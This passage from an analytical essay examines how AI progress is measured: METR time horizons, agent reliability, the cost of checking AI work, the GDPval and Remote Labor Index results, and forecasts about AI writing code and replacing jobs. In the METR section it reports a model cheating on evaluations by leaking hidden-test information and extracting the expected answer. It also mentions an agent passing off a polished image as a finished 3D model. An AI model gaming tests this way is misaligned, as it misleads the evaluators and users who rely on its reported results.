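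The human times are uncertain too. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) notes in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR averages only the times of successful attempts. When engineers fail at a task, it is probably harder than the successful times indicate, and allowing for those failures raises AI horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that shifts all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate.

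An error that affects some models more than others is a bigger threat to the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, METR's data contained only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of the tasks were public, so developers could have inflated some models' horizons, even unintentionally, by training them on similar problems.

METR also has to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR reported that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated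 such runs. An employer would face the same question, because software that passes its tests by exploiting a bug may be worthless to the customer.

### What an average success rate leaves out

Suppose two agents each succeed on half of all attempts. One always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. If a program can check the results, the second agent can try again after a failure, and five attempts would give it a 97 per cent chance of completing a given task. More attempts would not help the first agent, but its users could learn which tasks to give it.

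METR's results for GPT-5 lie between these extremes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore raise its success rate to about two-thirds, but probably not much higher.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, including consistency over repeated runs and robustness. A robust agent still performs well when someone rewords the instructions or a tool briefly stops working. An agent that books the right flight when asked for "the cheapest direct flight", but the wrong one when asked for "the direct flight that costs least", has acceptable average performance but poor robustness.

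They also measure whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong. If it marks 100 invoices as doubtful and all 50 errors are among them, a clerk has to check only those 100. If it is equally confident about every invoice, the clerk has to check all 1,000. The success rate is 95 per cent in both cases, but the agent saves much less work in the second.

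The remaining part is safety, which includes the severity of errors. One customer-service agent might fail on 20 refunds in every 1,000 by passing them to a colleague, while another fails on five by paying the wrong customers. The second agent has a higher success rate, but many shops would prefer the first.

Rabanser and colleagues used twelve measures of these qualities to test 14 models on two benchmarks. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Average success can therefore rise quickly without a similar rise in the qualities that let people leave an agent unsupervised. The models tested predate the strongest systems of 2026, so the results don't establish how reliable current systems are.

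### When 80 per cent is enough

Suppose a task costs $60 when a person does it. An AI attempt costs $3, checking the result costs $5, and a person redoes the task if the AI fails. If the check catches every failure, the average cost is

AI attempt + check + (chance of failure × cost of a person).

At 80 per cent success this comes to $3 + $5 + $12, or $20, which is a third of the original cost. At 50 per cent success it is still only $38. But if checking costs $45, as it might when a lawyer has to read a whole contract to find one bad clause, the average cost at 80 per cent success is $60, so using the AI saves nothing.

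A firm could also skip the check and save $57 on every task the AI gets right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage an unnoticed error does. If each error costs $1,000, the average loss per task is $200 at a success rate of 80 per cent and $1 at 99.9 per cent. If each error costs $1 million, the average loss is $1,000 per task even at 99.9 per cent. For an AI that suggests headlines to an editor, a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, and 80 per cent is more than enough. In a hospital that gives 2,000 doses of medicine a day, a success rate of 99.9 per cent would still mean two wrong doses a day.

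A forecast that AI will do a job "reliably" by a certain year therefore has to specify the consequences of an error and who is expected to notice it, as well as a percentage.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates compound over the many steps of a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a single error ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. People often use this argument to explain why impressive AI systems fail at long projects, and it is the idea behind Ord's constant failure rate.

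The usual reply is that agents can notice and correct their mistakes, as a programmer does when a warning reveals a typing error. If the agent in the example corrects nine out of ten errors before they do any damage, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and its success rate rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Making errors one-tenth as frequent at each step would have the same effect.

METR's curve seems to support the reply. In the 12-hour example, a constant failure rate would give 25 per cent success on 24-hour tasks, while the logistic curve gives 40 per cent. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also flatten the curve, even if the agent never corrected its mistakes, and METR has few tasks of that length. Ord noticed that people's success in METR's data also falls more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate would predict, and suggested that people may be better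 at recovering from mistakes.

Correction works best for errors that produce a visible symptom. It can't recall an email or reverse a payment that the recipient has already spent. Errors of judgment, such as studying the wrong quantity, are even harder to correct because every later step may run smoothly. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

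### The panel's forecast for the end of 2026

It will take years, perhaps decades, to find out whether the AGI forecast from the expert panel LEAP was right. In the same survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest 80 per cent horizon that any model would achieve on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

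METR published its result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. The result was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' figure could still have turned out right if progress had almost stopped, but anyone who had expected the horizon to rise slowly from 1.5 hours learned within three weeks that they were wrong.

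The panel's longer-term forecast looks cautious for the same reason. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, while the median superforecaster's date was 2028 and the public's 2037. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes. At METR's estimated doubling time since 2023, 131 days, a model would reach eight hours in early November 2026. At the slower rate since 2019, it would do so in early 2027. Those rates are for 50 per cent horizons, but METR finds that 80 per cent horizons have grown at a very similar rate. An expert who answered 2030 must have expected a sharp slowdown or given little weight to the trend.

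On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40. On 5 March, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Because she had given a number and a source, she could see this ten months before the end of the year.

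The answer was still uncertain even though the question was precise. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains Cotra's whole range of 15 to 40. Forecasters also have to predict which models METR will measure and which tasks it will use. METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate. In November 2026 METR changed its tasks again, so the result for the end of the year may depend on which version counts.

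### Software tasks and the rest of work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers, a reading METR itself rejects. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, while an experienced employee relies on old conversations and familiarity with the firm. A program can score the tasks, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can judge. In METR's original data, agents did worse on messier tasks, and a later study found that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

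One defense of the chart is that the trend matters more than the level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth with very different horizons. If horizons in some office job are a hundred times shorter than in software but double at the same rate, that job is fewer than seven doublings behind, or just under four years at one doubling every seven months. This argument is reasonable for fields where results are easy to check, because developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers. That is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct.

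METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tests some work of this kind and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results where judgment matters. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks bear on whether AI could automate AI research, since researchers must constantly judge which experiments and arguments are good.

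Companies' records of their own work suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. The extrapolation gives the best models an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

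Part of that gap comes from how the figures were compared. The 26.7 hours is an estimate based on other benchmarks, not a METR measurement, and it describes the strongest model from any company. When Naam matches each company's data with the estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If nobody could complete a quarter of the requests at every length, no AI could reach 80 per cent success at any length. METR removes faulty tasks from its tests, but offices still have to deal with them, so the lower figures from the companies' data may reflect what employees experience while understating what the models can do.

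A smaller trial provides similar evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

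## Two tests of whether AI can do paid work

Exposure ratings are judgments about which tasks AI could help with, and time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks. In autumn 2025, two groups instead tested AI systems on samples of paid work from many fields, with very different results. On OpenAI's GDPval, professionals rated the best system's work at least as good as an expert's in nearly half of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best system completed 2.5 per cent of projects to a standard a client would accept.

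### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations for *GDPval*, including lawyers, nurses and estate agents. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. From each sector, they took the occupations with the largest total wages among those in which at least 60 per cent of the tasks are digital.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a client. The AI gets written instructions with all the context it needs, plus any reference files, and must usually produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

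OpenAI's published scores come from 220 of the tasks. An expert in the same occupation compares the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best original score, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of comparisons. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

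By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties, for a total of 74 per cent (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*). Epoch AI's GDPval page shows only wins by default, so the same result can appear as 60 or 74 per cent.

Newer models are stronger, but the more recent rankings don't measure how often they beat a professional. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the test that scores models by comparing them with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 1,866 points, just ahead of two rivals.

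### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected work that people had already done. Most of it came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who received an average of $41 for each sample. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include architecture, video, product design, music and data analysis. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features.

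The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median was $200. An AI agent received the client's brief and files, with the instruction "Do not ask any questions."

Three evaluators compared each result with the freelancer's version and decided by majority vote whether the AI had succeeded, meaning that its work satisfied the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. These were mostly cheap, together worth 1.2 per cent of the total price. Many failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupted files, drawings that looked like a child's, and in one case an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

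In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3. Many reports give the first figure released for Fable 5, 16.1 per cent. That figure covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* ("The big ranking of AI workers", 2026). If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6 per cent.

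### Why the scores are so far apart

The gap remains when the same model takes both tests.

| | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 71 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| Best score at launch | 47.6 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
| Best score, July 2026 | – | 15.8 per cent |

GDPval's tasks come with unusually clear instructions, which help AI. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. But the freelance briefs also contained everything needed to do the work, so unclear instructions can't explain much of the gap between the two tests' results.

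A GDPval task usually calls for a single file, while a freelance project often has several parts that must all be good and fit together. Errors compound across these parts as they do across the steps of a long task, so an agent with a 60 per cent chance of getting each of five parts right has only an 8 per cent chance of completing the project. About 15 per cent of the agents' deliverables had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. The need to complete whole projects probably explains a substantial part of the gap between the two tests, though the published scores don't show how much.

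**Length.** Task length explains little of the gap in scores between the two tests. Brand and Burnham thought it was one reason for the low scores on the freelance projects, which took people about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, and models do become less successful on GDPval as tasks get longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped its freelance projects by length, the newer models did no worse on the long ones. An AI may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a musician can transcribe quickly, yet take minutes to make a digital artwork that would take a person hours. METR's method of measuring time horizons therefore doesn't work on these projects.

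The **kind of work** is probably the largest cause. A 3D model or an animation is much harder for an AI to inspect and correct than a slide. Agents' successes on the index were mostly in audio, images, reports and code for interactive charts. Visual formats are not a handicap in themselves, because Claude Opus 4.1 did better on GDPval with slides and spreadsheets than with plain text, though The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat formatting may have swayed the graders.

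The choice of projects added to the difference. Mazeika and colleagues left out Upwork's content-writing category because AI could already do many of those projects, and most legal work for privacy reasons. GDPval, by contrast, consists largely of research and writing. If a broader index had one writing project for every nine of the present kind, and Fable 5 could do three-quarters of the writing projects, Fable 5's score would rise from 15.8 to about 22 per cent.

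**Grading.** Preference and acceptance are different standards. A client may accept a report that is slightly worse than an expert's, and an expert may prefer the better of two unusable reports. GDPval would have been much easier under an acceptance standard. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated only about 29 per cent of it bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest acceptable but not as good as the professional's. If all the work that won or tied was also usable, GPT-5 produced usable work on roughly 80 per cent of tasks, twice its official score.

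The index requires AI work to match the freelancer's as well as be acceptable, so its rule is similar to counting wins and ties on GDPval. A more important difference is that the index's evaluators knew which version was the freelancer's, which could have biased them against AI. Two of the researchers rechecked a random sample of 50 projects and found no wrongly rejected work. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent, which would raise the best original score to 8 per cent at most. The recheck was not described as blind either, but bias would have to be very large to explain a gap of 45 percentage points.

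The first agents on the index had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software a designer would use. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised drafts until they improved. Better tools clearly helped, so better models don't explain all of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and still scored under 4 per cent.

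### What the scores leave out

Finding out what a client wants is a large part of many jobs, and neither test includes it. A designer, for example, might ask who will use a logo before drawing it. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model asks questions when the answer could change the result, but it would get no credit on either test for a good question. The index also excludes work that depends on contact with clients, such as tutoring, and work that needs a team.

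Leaving out revisions may make AI look worse than it is. Freelancers often send a draft, hear that the colours are wrong and fix them. An AI that submitted the same draft would fail on the index. The critic used in the newer tests can find some faults, but it can't supply the client's preferences.

Someone also has to take responsibility for errors. About 3 per cent of GPT-5's losses on GDPval were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. That is fewer than one task in 50, but GDPval's score counts each of them the same as a loss for a dull presentation.

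The largest omission for an employer is the cost of supervision. One of the index's measures, "autoflation", estimates how much AI could lower the total price of the projects. For each project, it uses the cost of the freelancer or of the cheapest AI that succeeded, whichever is lower. It therefore leaves out the cost of failed attempts and the time needed to work out which attempts succeeded.

### When a 50 per cent success rate saves money

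Suppose an analyst who costs $50 an hour takes eight hours to write a report, for a total of $400. An AI can produce one for $10, and half of its reports are good enough. The analyst checks each one and rewrites the bad ones from scratch, which adds an average of $200 per report. Whether the firm saves money depends on how long the check takes.

| Time to check | AI | Checking | Rewriting half | Total | Compared with $400 |
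|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10 | $50 | $200 | $260 | saves $140 |
| 2 hours | $10 | $100 | $200 | $310 | saves $90 |
| 4 hours | $10 | $200 | $200 | $410 | loses $10 |
| 5 hours | $10 | $250 | $200 | $460 | loses $60 |

Rearranging the earlier formula for the average cost of a task shows that using the AI saves money if

success rate > (cost of AI attempt + cost of checking) ÷ cost of a person doing the task.

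GDPval provides figures for this formula. On average, a task cost $361 for a professional to do and $86 to check, and the AI cost less than a dollar. The break-even success rate was therefore about 24 per cent. GPT-4o, with a success rate of 12.5 per cent, would have raised costs by about a tenth. GPT-5, at 39 per cent, would have cut them by 15 per cent, and a model at 50 per cent would cut them by about a quarter.

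These savings would be much larger if GPT-5's work needed no checking or correction. It would then be 474 times cheaper and 90 times faster than a professional, rather than 1.18 times cheaper and 1.12 times faster.

In the example with a two-hour check, a second attempt after each failure lowers the average cost from $310 to $265 if failures are random, but raises it to $365 if the AI always fails on the same reports.

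The calculation is unfair to AI because firms often check people's work too. It also assumes that the analyst rewrites a bad report from scratch, when correcting a few paragraphs might be enough. But it is too generous to AI in assuming that the check catches every serious error.

The same arithmetic applies to the Remote Labor Index. If the projects Fable 5 completed successfully were of average price, its 15.8 per cent score would save a client about $100 per project attempted. The Center for AI Safety let it spend up to $150 per project. An agent that spent the full amount every time would lose money even before counting the cost of checking its work, although most projects were supposed to finish below the limit.

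Using another AI to check the work would cost less, but the Center for AI Safety found that its automated judge accepted too many projects. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge could discover this only by opening the model in the right software, which AI agents were bad at.

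### From test scores to claims about jobs

Scale AI introduced the index with the question "Can AI actually automate jobs?" The question is ambiguous because freelancers use "job" for a single commission, while most other people use it for permanent employment. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* is accurate if "jobs" means the projects in the test, but not if it means freelance work as a whole, because the index leaves out writing and anything that requires talking to the client.

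Inbenta, which sells AI for customer conversations, goes further in *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs* (2026). The headline presents a result about what agents can do as a claim about what they are already doing, although no client had hired Fable 5 for these projects.

People have also exaggerated AI's failures. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* said that AI agents fail at "97% of real remote work tasks". Mazeika and colleagues excluded a kind of remote work because AI was good at it, but still concluded that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond AI.

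GDPval's results have also been overstated. The headline of BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans* refers to "a wide range of jobs", although GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons and attempted only separate tasks. In the same article, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, made the more careful claim that people in these occupations could use AI to "offload some of their work". That claim doesn't go beyond what GDPval measured, provided that checking the AI's work doesn't use up the time saved. Brand and Burnham say that even a perfect score on either test would not show that AI could replace whole jobs. They expect workers to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

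*The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, from the Center for AI Safety, also discusses the center's index alongside more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The index can't confirm the companies' explanation, because nobody tested whether AI could do the work of the people who lost their jobs.

Freelancers can lose work to AI even if AI scores low on the index. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (roughly, "Freelance platforms' data show it is getting harder to earn money on the side", 2026) reports that Upwork told investors AI was reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. Most of the index's projects fall in that price range. The data firm Vollna's figures for 2025 show writing postings down 32 per cent and translation postings down 20 per cent.

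Other causes may have contributed to those declines, and demand has grown elsewhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. But a freelancer can still lose a commission to an AI whose work would fail both tests. A shopkeeper who writes her product descriptions with ChatGPT only needs them to be good enough for her, and never compares them with a professional's.

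## Forecasts that AI would write most code and remove entry-level office jobs

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. In May he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. People still cite these forecasts, both for and against him. The deadline for the code forecast passed in September 2025, while the jobs forecast runs until May 2030.

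### Which code, and who directed it

On 10 March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs, Amodei said he thought the world was three to six months from the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", according to a transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). In twelve months, he said, AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". He immediately added that a programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

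Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share. Early the next year, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described the forecast as one about lines of code and said it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He also called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean that 90 per cent of software engineers would no longer be needed.

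Amodei then listed harder milestones: AI writing all the code, doing 90 per cent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, and doing all the tasks engineers do today. A later milestone is a 90 per cent fall in demand for engineers, which he also expects. The table shows how the forecast fares on several readings, including some he never intended.

| What "90 percent of the code" could mean | By September 2025 | By late 2026 |
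|---|---|---|
| New lines at Anthropic, with people directing the work | probably right, on Amodei's word | right |
| New lines across the whole world | almost certainly wrong | not established |
| New lines, with nobody directing the work | wrong | not established |
| Software engineers' tasks, from start to finish | wrong | not established |
| A 90 per cent fall in demand for engineers | wrong | wrong |

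The claim about Anthropic is plausible, but Amodei gave neither a count nor the date on which the company passed 90 per cent. Whether the share reaches 90 per cent could depend on how the code is counted. If programmers accept 900 lines from an AI and type 100 themselves, AI has written 90 per cent of the lines. If they then delete half of the AI's lines before merging the work into the finished program, its share of the merged code is 82 per cent.

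Amodei's own account of how companies adopt AI is a good reason to reject the worldwide reading. He told Patel that large firms adopt coding tools many months later than start-ups because of legal checks and security permissions. A six-month forecast could hardly come true worldwide if many large employers needed longer than that to start using the tools.

Nobody can directly measure how much of the world's code AI writes, because much of that code is private, but studies of people who adopt AI tools allow a rough minimum. If a programmer's output doubles and she types no more by hand than before, AI must be writing at least half of it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated that adopting three successive generations of AI tools multiplied the lines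 a developer produced by 17.3. By the same reasoning, AI would be writing at least 94 per cent of those developers' lines.

The minimum is much lower for whole firms. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found that lines of code rose by 30 per cent after companies adopted AI agents, which implies that AI wrote at least 23 per cent of the new total. Its true share was probably higher, because AI also writes lines that people would otherwise have typed. These firms include engineers who may barely use AI, so enthusiastic users could have passed 90 per cent long before their industry did.

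### Why most of the code is not most of the work

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, pointed out to Amodei that compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software. By that measure, automation reached 100 per cent decades ago, and programmers kept their jobs. Amodei agreed that the share of lines written by AI is different from the gain in productivity.

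The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the resulting gain in a programmer's output. In a simplified example, a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week typing code and the rest on design, testing, meetings and reading other people's work. If AI takes over 90 per cent of the typing, it saves her 10.8 hours. She can then produce the same software in 29.2 hours, or 37 per cent more in a full week. If checking the AI's code takes an extra five hours, the gain falls to 17 per cent.

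Anthropic's staff reported a similarly modest gain around the time the forecast came due. The AI Futures Project cites internal surveys in which employees estimated how much AI sped up their coding. In September 2025, the median estimate among 30 of the heaviest users was 1.25 times. In April 2026, with a much stronger model, the average estimate was four times. The surveys covered different groups, and people may overestimate their own speed, but the results suggest that most of the benefit came after AI was already writing most lines of code.

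Demirer and colleagues examined how much of the extra code reached users. The tools that multiplied lines of code by 17.3 raised commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save, by 180 per cent. They raised the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 per cent and the number of releases, versions made available to users, by only 30 per cent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

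This is the weak-link pattern from the growth models. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so even unlimited code would add only a limited amount of software. Their estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

Chen and Stratton identify code review as the slow step. Most companies have a second engineer read new code before it goes into a product. The two economists used records of code, projects and meetings from 718 companies, covering January 2021 to March 2026, and compared companies that adopted AI at different times. After adopting agents, engineers submitted 23 per cent more changes for review. Reviews then took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and Chen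 and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent.

Chen and Stratton also checked whether AI had led engineers to take on bigger projects, so that the same number of finished pieces contained more software. They predicted how long each piece would take an engineer and found no change in the average. Their method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way. Early adopters may have been better run from the start, though Chen and Stratton argue that the delays in adoption came mostly from procurement.

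Newer data are slightly more favourable. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a November version of the study, with records up to August 2026. Lines of code rose by 44 per cent and finished work by 13.7 per cent. The increase in finished work was only borderline statistically significant, but it is just above the upper limit of the August version's estimate. Submitted changes took 56 per cent longer to be approved.

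Woodruff, who writes about software design, claimed that teams mostly approve AI's code without reading it properly. He withdrew the claim two days later because reviews had become slower and more thorough and reported bugs had not increased. Teams would have completed more work if they had reviewed changes less carefully, and he worries that managers will now push them to do so.

Review could become faster. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises by 58 per cent by 2031 if review improves at its current pace and by 341 per cent if it speeds up as fast as coding. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding product, described the same limit in a June 2026 talk, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. She said that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, but that verification, review and security did.

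### The automated coder, and dates that turn into "AGI"

The AI Futures Project forecasts a much harder milestone than AI writing a given share of lines of code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder as the point at which a leading AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition compares AI working alone with people working alone, so a company could pass this point and still keep every engineer, because engineers and AI together might do better than AI alone.

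No company will actually face that choice, so even someone who could read every future newspaper would struggle to date the milestone. The group therefore estimates the date from measurable quantities. It first relied on METR's time horizons. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added company revenue and coding uplift in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Coding uplift, their preferred measure, is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

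Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is *u* today, doubles in this sense every *d* months, and has to reach *U*, then

months to the automated coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The first row below uses those figures, and each other row changes one of them to a value that the AI Futures Project discusses.

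| Estimate changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers possible | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target of 32, as in the group's full model | 25 | September 2028 |

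The value chosen for today's uplift matters most, and it is also where the evidence conflicts most. The very low value comes from a METR experiment that measured working times. METR considers this value biased downwards because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. The high value comes from employees' estimates of their own speed.

In November, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Such a company would presumably make the same choice about its programmers, so the automated coder should arrive by then.

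They changed their minds mainly because of a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November 2026. They wrote that their model had been wrong and listed possible reasons. The group had published its probabilities three months earlier, so readers could see the size of the mistake.

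The group gives separate dates for the automated coder, the AI researcher, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence. In its charts, "AGI" means the AI that matches top experts. Journalists sometimes mix up these dates. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. But the same article later gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding.

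The starting date in that article is also wrong. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2029. Voss's headline was also nine months out of date, because the forecast came from January and the group had since moved its dates earlier, first in April and again in August.

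In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* had reported the same update and distinguished between coding and superintelligence. Its headline was less precise than the article, which explains that the new forecast contains no date for the destruction of humanity.

### What the jobs forecast said

Most people know Amodei's jobs forecast from a journalist's paraphrase in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which says that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent in the next one to five years. The closest direct quotation describes what Axios presents as one very possible scenario, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

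The forecast uses "could" without giving a probability, so almost no outcome would refute it. It also doesn't specify which jobs are entry-level, or whether the loss of half of them is measured against the number in 2025 or the number there would have been without AI. "One to five years" is usually read as May 2026 to May 2030. On that reading, low unemployment in 2026 can't refute the forecast.

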